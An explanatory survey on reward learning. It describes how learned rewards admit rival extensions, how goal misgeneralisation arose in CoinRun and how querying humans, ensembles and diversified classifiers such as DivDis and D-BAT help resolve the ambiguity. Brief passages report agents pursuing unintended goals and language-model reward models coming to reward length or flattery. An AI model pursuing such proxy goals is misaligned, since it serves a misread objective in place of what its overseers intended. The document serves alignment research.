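# Querying humans to choose between rival extensions of a learned reward

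## How a learned reward comes to have several possible meanings

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation an AI system can reach, or to each action it can take, with higher numbers for better ones. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. A programmer can write the rule in a line or two for a simple game, but not for carrying coffee across a cluttered table or giving good advice. For tasks like these, engineers infer a reward function, called a learned reward, from human data such as demonstrations of the task or a person's choices between pairs of attempts.

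Human data covers only some situations. Outside them, there is often more than one way to apply the learned reward that fits everything the person has shown or said so far. Each of these ways is a candidate extension. Two candidates can agree on every past example but lead to opposite actions in the next situation. One remedy is a query, a question whose answer gives evidence about which candidate the person meant. It can be as simple as showing two video clips and asking which is better. Researchers disagree about which queries an agent should ask, how far it should trust the answers, and whether people will always have an answer.

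### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable spot, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new setting competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

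The reward in this experiment was correct, since every coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any. The programmers wrote that reward, so CoinRun has no learned reward. But the agent includes a critic, which learns to predict how much reward lies ahead and closely resembles a learned reward. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic's predictions on 950 images from the game. Predicted reward was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

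They also made the end wall permeable. The critic's predictions peaked when the agent stood just in front of the wall, but the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The trained system therefore contained two different wrong readings of the same data, "be at the wall" and "go right", instead of the intended "get the coin". Anyone designing a query to choose between readings should expect more candidates than the two that come to mind first.

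In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then faced a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the training mazes don't show which.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the general problem in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Training picks one function from a large family according to how well it performs on the training data. If two functions both do well on that data but differ on new inputs, training may produce either one, depending on the network's built-in leanings and on chance, such as the random starting values of its parameters. In one example, they showed Gopher, a large language model, ten dialogues in which the computer asks a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. When the expression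 had no unknowns, as in "6 + 2", Gopher asked the user "What's 6?" The ten dialogues fit "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first" equally well.

If no human is asked which extension of a learned reward is right, other factors determine which one the agent follows. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, some on one goal and some on two goals in succession, and then offered them 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although training had done nothing to make them so. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. Shape tended to influence choices more than colour, and goals from the first stage of training still had an influence after the second.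 The choices thus depended on which features were easy for the network to detect and on the order of training, and there is no reason for either to match what the designer intended.

The original CoinRun result is now dated. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, report an agent that handles the moved coin with no new reward information, but the ambiguity that the game exposed remains.

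### Smiles and surveys

Stuart Armstrong gives another example, in which a system talks to users and each user ends the conversation by clicking either "I'm happy with that interaction" or "I'm disappointed". A happy click earns the system a reward of 1 and a disappointed click earns 0. Later the system becomes able to detect smiles, and its old records show that the users who smiled were almost exactly those who clicked "happy". Either the click or the smile could now define the reward.

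This is harmless as long as more smiles mean more "happy" clicks, but the two can separate. A smiling user may leave before the survey appears, or a bored one may click "happy" at random to make it go away. Aiming for smiles and aiming for clicks both fit all of the system's training data, so the data don't determine which it should do. Armstrong calls this model splintering, the breakdown of the features or concepts that a reward depends on when the world, or the system's model of the world, changes. He has also proposed a numerical measure of how badly a given reward has splintered.

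In the survey case the system's picture of the world grew, but the world itself can also change. In *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) give the example of an AI police officer that arrests heart transplant surgeons because it uses the old definition of death as the heart stopping. For most of history a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain occurred together, so it did no harm to define death by whichever was easiest to check. Surgery then made it possible for a patient's heart to stop without the other two following. Franklin and colleagues hold that every human concept outside mathematics is a similar bundle of correlated features, so any reward that depends on such concepts can splinter.

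### Why more of the same data does not settle it

The obvious response is to collect more data. For CoinRun, that could mean another million levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and it would achieve nothing. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call such levels non-distinguishing: every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the right one, so training on them never penalises perfect pursuit of the wrong goal. Bayes' rule makes the same point. For two candidates R₁ and R₂ and data D,

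P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = [P(D | R₁) / P(D | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)].

If both candidates make the data equally probable, the first bracket on the right equals 1 however large D is, so the odds between the candidates do not change.

Data of a new kind does help, sometimes in tiny amounts. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels and found that the agents went for it far more reliably. But this isn't guaranteed to work. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when levels that distinguish the two goals are rare enough, an agent can fail on all of them and still pass as well trained. If the total reward on each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of levels distinguish the goals, failing on all of those levels lowers the average reward by at most α. Suppose an agent counts as well trained when its average reward is within ε of the best possible.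 Then an agent with the wrong goal can pass whenever α is no larger than ε.

Their remedy is an adversary that searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. For an agent that ignores the coin, those are levels with the coin somewhere else. The method is provably robust under idealised training, and it did better than standard training in their experiments. But it assumes a reliable reward signal on the levels the adversary finds. In CoinRun, the programmers' reward provides that signal. A learned reward is least reliable on those levels, so the signal has to come from elsewhere, most naturally from the person whose intention the reward is meant to capture.

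Demonstrations can also leave it unclear whether a person doesn't care about a feature or wasn't paying attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a nearby laptop at widely varying distances. The laptop may not matter to them, or it may matter but they had too much else to attend to. In the paper's model, the probability of a demonstration depends on the product of two numbers for each feature: how much the person cares about it and how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. When attention is near zero, the product is near zero however much the person cares, so every degree of caring fits the demonstration equally well. More demonstrations given with the same inattention would not resolve the ambiguity.

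Some ambiguity in a learned reward is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit even an infinite amount of data, and that this does no damage if they all lead to the same result in use. For instance, doubling every number in a reward function doesn't change which behaviour is best. By the paper's test, the data is good enough if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same result for whatever we want to compute, such as a best policy. The rewards "get the coin" and "go right" pass this test while the coin stays at the end, but fail it once the coin moves. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) reports that many algorithms in the field ignored the ambiguity, and that it became a practical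 problem when researchers tried to use a recovered reward in a new environment.

Current reward models have this problem too. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, tested three leading reward models for robots on videos of real failures. All three gave rising scores as the video went on, even during the frames that showed the failure, because motion that looks like progress had accompanied success in their training data. According to *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), limited preference data does not rule out wrong rewards in the reward models that steer language models, and these models can end up rewarding length, keywords or flattery regardless of quality.

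Asking a person would do better than adding more data mostly because the person has seen more of the world than the training set contains. Franklin and colleagues attribute people's ability to spot these errors to the wider range of cases they have in mind. Someone who has played a platform game knows what coins are for, and the owner of the laptop knows whether coffee near it is a worry. But this holds only where the person already has a view. When surgeons first restarted stopped hearts, nobody could look up whether the patient had "really" died, so people had to decide what "died" would mean from then on.

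### The basic loop

Most query methods follow the same cycle. The agent keeps a list of candidate reward functions and assigns a probability to each. It finds a query for which the candidates predict different answers, asks the person, and raises the probability of the candidates that fit the reply. It then acts on the updated probabilities or asks again.

Suppose a CoinRun agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two candidate rewards, "get the coin" and "go right". Asking a person to compare two clips from a level with the coin at the far end wouldn't help, because both rewards rank the clips the same way. A more useful query takes both clips from a level with the coin halfway along, where one shows the agent taking the coin and the other shows it running past to the wall. If people pick the clip they prefer nine times out of ten, a choice of the coin clip raises the probability of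 "get the coin" to 0.9, and a second independent answer of the same kind raises it to about 0.99.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, built a working version for robot arms. Their robot first sorts the task's features into those the demonstrations taught well, those they left open, and those that are irrelevant. It keeps its beliefs about the well-taught features, discards its beliefs about the open ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones barely matter. Then it picks the pair of movements whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most, and tells the person which feature it is unsure about. If the person attends only to that feature, comparing two movements that agree on it yields no information. In simulation, starting from these adjusted beliefs gave 13% better results after five queries than the standard method, which starts from whatever the demonstrations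 seemed to imply.

In a study with 12 people, the sorted starting point and the explanations each improved the reward that the robot recovered. But the experimenters had told the robot which feature was badly taught, so the study provides little evidence about whether a robot would find that out for itself. In simulations with one open feature, results with explanations peaked early and then declined, because answers about the laptop alone don't show how to weigh it against everything else. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest.

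### Where the approaches part

There are four main positions on what to do about rival candidates:

- Ask where the candidates disagree, because a reliable answer there rules out at least one of them.
- Build a few deliberately different candidates first, then let a person pick one, which may take very few answers.
- Ask only when the answer would change what the agent does, because people's time is worth more than certainty about a distinction that nobody will act on.
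- Expect asking to run out, because in strange enough situations people have no settled view, or have one that depends on how the agent puts the question.

Much of the disagreement depends on practical facts. An agent has to notice an ambiguity before it can ask about it. The original CoinRun agents had no mechanism for that, though researchers have since studied agents that call for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. The methods also differ in how many answers they need, and a method that needs few may ask questions that are tiring or hard to answer. People make mistakes, contradict themselves and sometimes decline to choose. An AI model could answer in their place, but it may have learned the same wrong interpretation of the reward as the agent. A reply can also take hours, and the agent has to act in the meantime. Even standing still counts as an action, and in CoinRun it is a bad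 choice when an enemy is approaching.

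## Asking where the candidates disagree

The candidates that fit every answer so far form the version space. When they all predict the same answer to a query, getting that answer rules none of them out and wastes the person's time. One of the oldest query methods therefore asks only about cases in the disagreement region, where at least two of these candidates predict different answers. Skipping all other cases doesn't reduce accuracy, provided the version space contains the right candidate, because any answer that all the candidates predict is then correct.

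*Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) quantifies how often a random question is wasted. Let α be the probability that a randomly drawn case falls in the region where the surviving candidates disagree. A random question eliminates a candidate with probability α, which shrinks as the learner improves. When α is 0.02, about 49 in 50 random questions eliminate no candidates, whereas a question from inside that region always eliminates at least one. The agent can also use α to decide when to stop, because a surviving candidate can differ from the right one only inside that region and is therefore wrong on at most a fraction α of cases.

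### The Cohn, Atlas and Ladner procedure

The procedure assumes a large supply of cases that cost almost nothing to draw, and a person whose verdicts are expensive but always correct.

1. Start with every candidate that fits the data so far.
2. Draw a case and work out each survivor's verdict on it.
3. If the verdicts match, skip the case.
4. If at least two differ, ask the person.
5. Strike out every candidate that the answer contradicts, and go back to step 2.

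Suppose a robot carrying coffee can take 1,000 paths past a laptop, numbered from the closest to the furthest. The owner objects to every path up to some cut-off and accepts the rest. There are 1,001 candidates, one for each place the cut-off can fall, including before the first path and after the last. Asking about path 500 leaves at most 501 of them. If the owner objects, the robot needn't ask about paths 1 to 499, because they are unacceptable under every remaining candidate. Repeatedly asking about the middle of what remains leaves at most 251 candidates, then 126, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, so ten answers are enough to settle all 1,000 paths.

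The procedure as written is less selective. It takes cases in whatever order they come and asks about any in the disagreement region, even one at the edge, where the answer may remove only one candidate. With the paths in random order and the cut-off near the middle, it needs about 14 questions on average. A robot that asked the owner about every path in random order would need about 667 before it had asked about the two paths on either side of the cut-off.

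Researchers call this style of learning "mellow". Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, explains that it is the least one can expect of a sensible method, since it never asks for what it could infer but does not look for especially informative cases. Query by committee, a related method, ranks cases by how informative they are likely to be. It draws a few candidates at random according to their current probabilities, and prefers cases that divide them evenly to cases where only one disagrees with the rest.

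The procedure can fail if either of its assumptions is false. A single wrong answer permanently eliminates the right candidate. If the right candidate was never on the list, agreement among the remaining candidates doesn't show that they are correct.

### From a version space to an ensemble

Nobody can list every neural network that fits a set of answers. Cohn and colleagues already saw that an exact version space could require an exponentially growing number of networks. In theory the list isn't necessary. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, score each case z by the widest gap between any two functions that still roughly fit each other on the cases already chosen:

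b(z) = max |f(z) − f′(z)|.

Their agent first explores without any reward, then repeatedly picks the case with the largest b. A person labels the action in each chosen case as good or bad. They prove that this leads to near-optimal behaviour even when some answers are wrong, and that the number of questions doesn't grow with the complexity of the environment. The proof assumes that one of the candidates is the function that describes the person's answers.

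In practice, engineers train an ensemble, which is a handful of networks trained on the same data with different random starting values or on different samples of the data. They use the spread of the networks' predictions as a stand-in for the version space. The spread shows where a person's answer would help choose between the networks, which a single network's prediction can't show. Suppose three networks each put the probability that a person will prefer clip A to clip B at 0.5. If that is right, the answer will be close to a coin flip, and it can't help choose between the networks because they all gave it the same probability. If they predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the answer is evidence about which network is right.

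*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used an ensemble of three reward predictors. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. The system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed the contractors those on which the three predictions varied most. With 700 answers per task, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. In a separate demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, which were collected in under an hour.

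To test whether the selection rule contributed to these successes, the researchers repeated the tasks with randomly chosen pairs, using a program that answered according to the true reward. In some tasks, choosing by disagreement did worse than choosing at random. Human error can't explain this, because no human was answering. Christiano and colleagues called their rule "a crude approximation" and would have preferred to rank queries by how useful the answer would be to the agent. Still, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes the method as improving efficiency in about three quarters of the tasks.

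### Asking about things that have not happened

Christiano's system could ask people only about clips of its agent's behavior. If an agent trains on CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the wall, it never produces a clip with the coin anywhere else, so the system can't ask the one question that would distinguish "get the coin" from "go right".

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the gap with the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a train run on or divert it to another track. One candidate reward minimises the number of people harmed, and another forbids harming someone by diverting the train. They conflict only when the other track has people on it, but fewer than the current track, and this situation may never occur in training.

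Their method, ReQueST, makes such cases up. From recorded experience it learns a model of what situations look like and how actions change them. It then searches for an imagined sequence of events τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful it would be to ask about τ, p is how likely the model finds it, and λ sets the balance between the two. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, the ensemble retrains, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with the reward model. Only then does the agent act. J takes four forms in turn:

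- disagreement within the ensemble;
- high predicted reward, to catch bad behaviour that the reward model scores as good;
- low predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe behaviour;
- distance from anything the person has already labelled.

Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated users. In a navigation task, the agent started training in the lower left of a map, near the goal, and started the test in the upper right, near a trap. Agents that asked only about their own movements in training never learned about the trap and failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. ReQueST also outperformed the alternatives in a car-racing game and on images of handwritten digits, where training used 5 to 9 and the test used 0 to 4.

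The set-up helped ReQueST, though. The image model had seen all ten digits, and the researchers programmed the rules of movement for the navigation task by hand, so the system could generate unfamiliar cases from the start. A rival that asked the user about random imagined cases learned more slowly than ReQueST on digits and navigation. Much of the improvement over the original rivals probably came from being able to ask about the trap at all, and choosing the questions made learning faster. Dropping the disagreement queries hurt performance on both of those tasks, while in car racing, dropping the low-reward queries hurt most. When the researchers tested digits and navigation on the same situations as in training, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods and sometimes did worse. In car racing, it did better than them even though the training and test situations were the same.

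Whether an agent needs to invent cases depends on what its real cases cover. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) settles this for a simple family of candidates, each of which divides all cases into two classes by a flat boundary through a fixed point. If the real cases cover every direction from that point and don't concentrate on any one flat surface, a learner restricted to them needs almost as few answers as one that can invent cases. If either condition fails, the restricted learner can need vastly more answers, even with unlimited real cases. CoinRun's training levels have this kind of gap in coverage.

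### Tests on language models

Results have mostly been disappointing for the reward models that steer language models. Gleave and Irving trained an ensemble on people's choices between pairs of summaries. For each query, they took 16 pairs and obtained the human verdict on the pair where the ensemble's members disagreed most, up to a total of 4,096 verdicts. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs. Querying the pairs where the model was least confident didn't help either.

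*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result in a larger test. The researchers collected answers to each prompt from 30 language models, used an ensemble to choose two of the answers, and had another language model judge which was better. Choosing the pair with the greatest uncertainty raised a reward model's benchmark score by 0.297, against 0.278 for random pairs, but the researchers don't count differences under 0.02 as significant. Language models trained directly on the same comparisons did worse than with random pairs, gaining 0.016 on average against 0.046.

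When the ensemble instead picked pairs in which one answer could plausibly be much better than the other, the gains rose to 0.339 for the reward model and 0.120 for the language models. Melikidze and colleagues explain that a wide gap in quality gives a clear label, while a choice between two similar answers is mostly noise. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the opposite intuition, that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and so the most informative. Either view can be right, depending on how reliably the judge can tell two close answers apart.

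Methods that use a model's own uncertainty in place of an ensemble have done little better. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found negligible gains over random choice on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and each round took about 20 times as long. The exception was a small model that sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs, and selection prevented that loss. In simulated robotics, *LEMUR* (2026) reports a modest gain from asking about the most uncertain pairs, but the amount of behaviour shown in each query mattered more.

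Part of the explanation may be that these tests left little room for improvement. If every question inside the disagreement region is equally useful, perfect selection beats random choice by a factor of 1/α, where α is the share of available questions in that region. When half of all available pairs divide the candidates, that is a factor of two. Oh and colleagues similarly suggest that a language model's own answers are varied and informative enough for random picks to work. Rival extensions of a reward, however, disagree only in rare cases. If only 2% of levels have the coin away from the wall, perfect selection could beat random choice by a factor of fifty. The language-model results are therefore weak evidence about the situations where disagreement should help most, but in those situations the ensemble has to detect the rare cases.

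### When every member makes the same mistake

The main objection to the method is that it may not. Suppose each network's prediction for a case is the true reward, plus an error b that all the networks share, plus an independent error of its own with mean zero and variance σ². The spread of the predictions reflects σ² alone, because b shifts them all equally. With m networks, the expected squared error of their average is

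b² + σ²/m.

Adding networks shrinks only the second term. Five networks trained on levels with the coin at the wall could all learn to reward reaching the wall instead of the coin. If the coin were then placed halfway along the level, they would all make the same mistake, and there would be no disagreement to prompt the agent to ask a human.

Cohn and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they used a single network and asked about points where its output was neither clearly yes nor clearly no. The true "yes" area had two separate parts, and the first random sample missed the one on the right. The network's output there became a clear "no", so ten more rounds of questions still missed that part. Overestimating the disagreement region wastes some questions, but underestimating it is worse, they explain, because the learner may never ask about part of the problem. A few networks drawn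 from a huge version space will usually underestimate the region.

Gleave and Irving tested how well an ensemble's spread on each case predicts its error, treating a reward model trained on the full data as the truth. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if spread ordered the errors perfectly, was at most 0.36, and larger ensembles improved it only modestly. They suspect that the networks were too alike because all of them started from the same pre-trained language model. Building an ensemble from one model remains common. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, ensembles are the predominant approach, and many consist of small add-ons to one shared network.

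Gleave and Irving propose pre-training several separate models, perhaps smaller ones, as a remedy. This would be costly, and they expect a trade-off, because fine-tuning needs few human answers precisely when it stays close to what a model learned in pre-training. *RewardUQ* recommends starting from a model already tuned for judging answers, which could make a shared error smaller but wouldn't reveal it.

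An easier remedy is to ask some questions about cases where the ensemble shows little disagreement, as ReQueST does with its high-reward queries. Early in the navigation task, its reward model wrongly predicted that because the goal was good, states further up and to the right were good too. The system asked about the far corner because the predicted reward there was high, and the simulated user corrected the error by labeling it "neutral". Such queries can expose a mistake that every network shares, but only if the mistake is to overestimate the reward.

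To avoid relying on chance for variety, Cohn and colleagues kept two networks that both fit all the answers, one that labeled as few cases as possible positive and one that labeled as many as possible. They then asked about cases where the two disagreed. More recent methods also train candidates to differ on purpose, and some need very few questions to choose between them.

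## Building diverse candidates and picking one

Models in an ordinary ensemble often learn the same easy feature. Engineers can instead train candidates to fit the training data but differ on new cases. If the intended function is among them, a person only has to identify it, which can take far fewer answers than teaching it from scratch.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) developed a method of this kind, called DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. They tested it on classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. Classifiers have no goals in the usual sense, but they can go wrong in the same way as the CoinRun agents. Shah and colleagues' examples of goal misgeneralisation include several classifiers, such as an image classifier that had in effect learned to detect snow.

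### A cow in the desert

Suppose every cow in a set of labelled pictures stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background would both label every picture correctly. Asking a person to label one picture of a cow in the desert would show which classifier is right, but only if both are available to compare. Ordinary training tends to produce only the one that uses the easier feature.

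DivDis trains a single neural network with several output layers, called heads. Each head gives its own verdict on a picture, but they share the rest of the network, so an extra head costs little. Besides the labelled pictures, training uses a set of unlabelled ones from the new setting, where both animals appear on both backgrounds. The heads f₁, f₂ and so on learn by minimising

Σᵢ L_fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ),

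where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the second and third terms.

- L_fit(fᵢ) is head i's error on the labelled pictures. It keeps every head consistent with the data.
- L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' verdicts on the unlabelled pictures, meaning how much one verdict helps in guessing the other. If ŷᵢ is head i's verdict, it equals D_KL(p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ)p(ŷⱼ)). D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here how far the two verdicts are from being independent.
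- L_reg(fᵢ) is D_KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)), the gap between the proportions of cows and camels that head i reports on the unlabelled pictures and the proportions p(y) that the designer expects. Without it, a head could differ from the others by calling every new picture a cow.

Rewarding the heads for disagreeing wouldn't ensure that they use different features, because a head can disagree with a background classifier on every new picture by reversing its outputs, and that head still relies only on the background. A penalty on mutual information discourages this. If the new pictures are spread evenly over the four combinations of animal and background, two identical background heads share one bit of information, and so do a background head and its opposite. An animal head and a background head share none, because knowing that a picture shows sand doesn't help in guessing the animal. These two heads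 disagree on half of the new pictures.

Once the heads are trained, DivDis ranks each unlabelled picture x by the total disagreement about it,

Σᵢ≠ⱼ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|.

A cow on grass scores close to zero and a cow in the desert scores high. A person labels the highest-scoring pictures, 16 in most of the experiments, and the system keeps the head that gets the most right. The number of labels needed depends on how many heads there are and how far the best one is ahead of the next, not on the size of the network.

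### What the experiments found

The main test used Waterbirds, which contains pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Lee and colleagues removed every training picture in which the bird and the background didn't match, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They then reported the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, where random guessing would score 50%.

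DivDis scored 82.4%. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, and adding the picking step raised that only to 36.0%, so most of the improvement came from training the heads to differ. Labels for the pictures the networks disagree on most help little if both networks rely mainly on the background.

DivDis also needed few labels. On Waterbirds and on a similarly altered set of celebrity photographs, it outperformed two other methods with only four labelled pictures from the new setting, while the other methods had 128. One added the labelled pictures to its training set, and the other used them to retrain the last layer of its network. The comparison somewhat favours DivDis because the other methods did not use the unlabelled pictures.

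In another test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and the classifier was meant to rely on the photograph. During training, a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. In the test images, any digit could appear with either vehicle. DivDis classified more than 75% of these images correctly, while the rival methods did no better than chance. The system needed only one label to find the better head when it chose which image to have labeled, compared with about 32 when it picked images at random.

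Chest X-rays provide a natural example. In one large collection, many patients with a collapsed lung had a drain in their chest because doctors had already started treating them. A classifier that looks for the drain is useless for patients who haven't been treated yet. For patients without a drain, DivDis made a small but real improvement, raising a standard measure of accuracy from 0.717 to 0.737, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

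DivDis had its weakest result, 55.0% on the worst group, on the ordinary version of the celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise hair colour, and gender is a misleading clue with some exceptions. A rival method that trains a second time, with more weight on the examples it first got wrong, reached 81.1%, but only when the researchers tuned its settings using labels for the misleading feature. Without those labels, the rival scored 40.6%, while DivDis still scored 55.0%. DivDis is designed for training data without exceptions, so a method that learns from exceptions can do better when they are present.

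Lee and colleagues also made four fully confounded versions of the celebrity data, each with a different pair of features. DivDis scored between 67.1% and 85.6% on the worst group and beat the alternatives on three of the four versions. Ordinary training did better than DivDis on the other version, where the label was wavy hair and the misleading feature was high cheekbones.

### Picking a head without labels

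A person can also choose a head by inspecting which parts of an image it relies on. Lee and colleagues did this with Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the regions of an image that most affect a network's output. On a training image that joined a digit to a photograph, both heads made the same prediction, but one relied on the digit and the other on the photograph. Anyone who knows that the photograph is what matters can choose the right head from that one image, without labeling anything or needing an image on which the heads disagree.

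Heat maps work best when the candidates respond to different parts of the image. They could separate a head that responds to the coin from one that responds to the wall, but they couldn't show whether a head responds to the colour or the shape of the yellow gem in the maze, because both occupy the same pixels. Other tools can describe a network's features in words, but they can mislead too. *Probing the Probes* (2025) examined probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity to locate a concept. The probes often achieved high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. A person who picks a head because a probe labels it "coin" might therefore be choosing one that detects something usually found near coins.

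### Independence or opposition

In the same year, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, argued that mutual information is the wrong measure. Their method, D-BAT, trains separate models one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way. The second has to fit the labelled data and contradict the first on the unlabelled data, by minimising the following for each unlabelled case:

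−log(p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0)).

Here p₁(0) is the probability that the first model assigns to class 0, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The sum in brackets is the probability of getting opposite classes if we sample one class independently from each model.

D-BAT was tested on digits whose colour matched their value throughout training. On new digits with random colours, a model trained the ordinary way classified 12.3% correctly, while D-BAT's second model classified 90.2% correctly.

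Their objection to independence is easiest to see when the unlabelled pictures contain only cows on sand and camels on grass. The animal classifier and the background classifier then disagree on every picture, so their mutual information is as high as possible. DivDis would therefore penalise the pair it should find, whereas D-BAT would favour it.

But if the unlabelled pictures contain all four combinations of animal and background in equal numbers, D-BAT is the one that fails. Its second model has to disagree with the background classifier even on cows standing on grass, so it must classify them as camels, which contradicts the labelled data.

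Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, proved that each side is right about its own case in a simple two-dimensional problem. Independence finds the intended classifier when it agrees with the misleading one on half of the unlabelled data, and opposition finds it when they never agree. On images that joined digits to photographs, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the data didn't suit the method. The effect was in the same direction but much smaller on celebrity photographs, where they measured average accuracy using a version of DivDis that trains its heads one after another:

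| How often the two features agree in the unlabelled data | Opposition (D-BAT) | Independence (DivDis) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| Half the time | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| Always | 74.6% | 73.2% |

A designer can't determine this proportion from the unlabelled data, since it depends on which feature is intended. The designer could estimate it by labelling some randomly chosen new cases and counting how often an ordinary classifier gets them right, but that uses some of the labels the method was supposed to save.

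### When the assumptions fail

Both methods need unlabelled data from the new setting or a similar one. In their digit-and-photograph task, Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the cars and trucks in the unlabelled images with other objects, such as frogs and cats, and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0%. A similar substitution made no difference with the coloured digits. They also note that if the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the labelled ones, the second model can detect which set an image belongs to and flip its predictions only on the unlabelled ones, without learning another feature.

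*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein and Scimeca, 2024) removes the need for separate data by finding difficult examples in the training set and having the models disagree on those. This improved results on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. It seems less promising for a fully confounded task, because even the difficult examples don't separate the confounded features. A blurred photograph of a cow on grass, for example, still shows both the cow and the grass. Variety in the data is hard to replace. In synthetic tests of methods for removing misleading features, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) found that greater variety improved the choice of features more than anything else tried, including ten times as many samples.

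The intended function also has to be among the heads, and Benoit and colleagues show that diversity alone doesn't ensure this. With four new pictures and two classes, there are seven ways to label the pictures such that any two agree on at most half of them and none gets more than half right. In general, for N new cases there can be 2N − 1 candidates that fit the training data, differ from each other in this sense, and do no better than guessing on the new cases. DivDis can do well with two heads only because neural networks are more likely to learn some features than others, and the intended feature is sometimes one of the likelier ones.

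Those features depend on the network. Benoit and colleagues reran DivDis on fully confounded Waterbirds with the original code and got 70.5%, about 12 points below the 2022 figure. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because they used a different version of the dataset and turned off a step that adds altered copies of the training images. But they also assumed that the picking step always finds the best head, which should have helped. The 70.5% came from a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Without that training, the same network scored 25.0%. Nine other starting points, which differed in network design or earlier training, gave between 7.8% and 49.4%.

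Going from two heads to five didn't meaningfully improve performance, and using 64 heads reduced it. Lee and colleagues had reported more encouraging results on images made of four smaller pictures, each of which predicted the label on its own. In that test, four heads found more of the four features than two did. But on the hardest feature, the best head was only 53.4% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing and 68.7% for a network trained directly on that feature.

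The picking step may not reveal that the right candidate is missing. If two heads disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must match the person's answer. In CoinRun, the critic had learned "be at the wall" and the agent had learned "go right". If those were the two heads, a single label would select one of them even though the person wanted the coin. More labels would help, because a head that gets several wrong is probably not the intended function, even if it beats the others.

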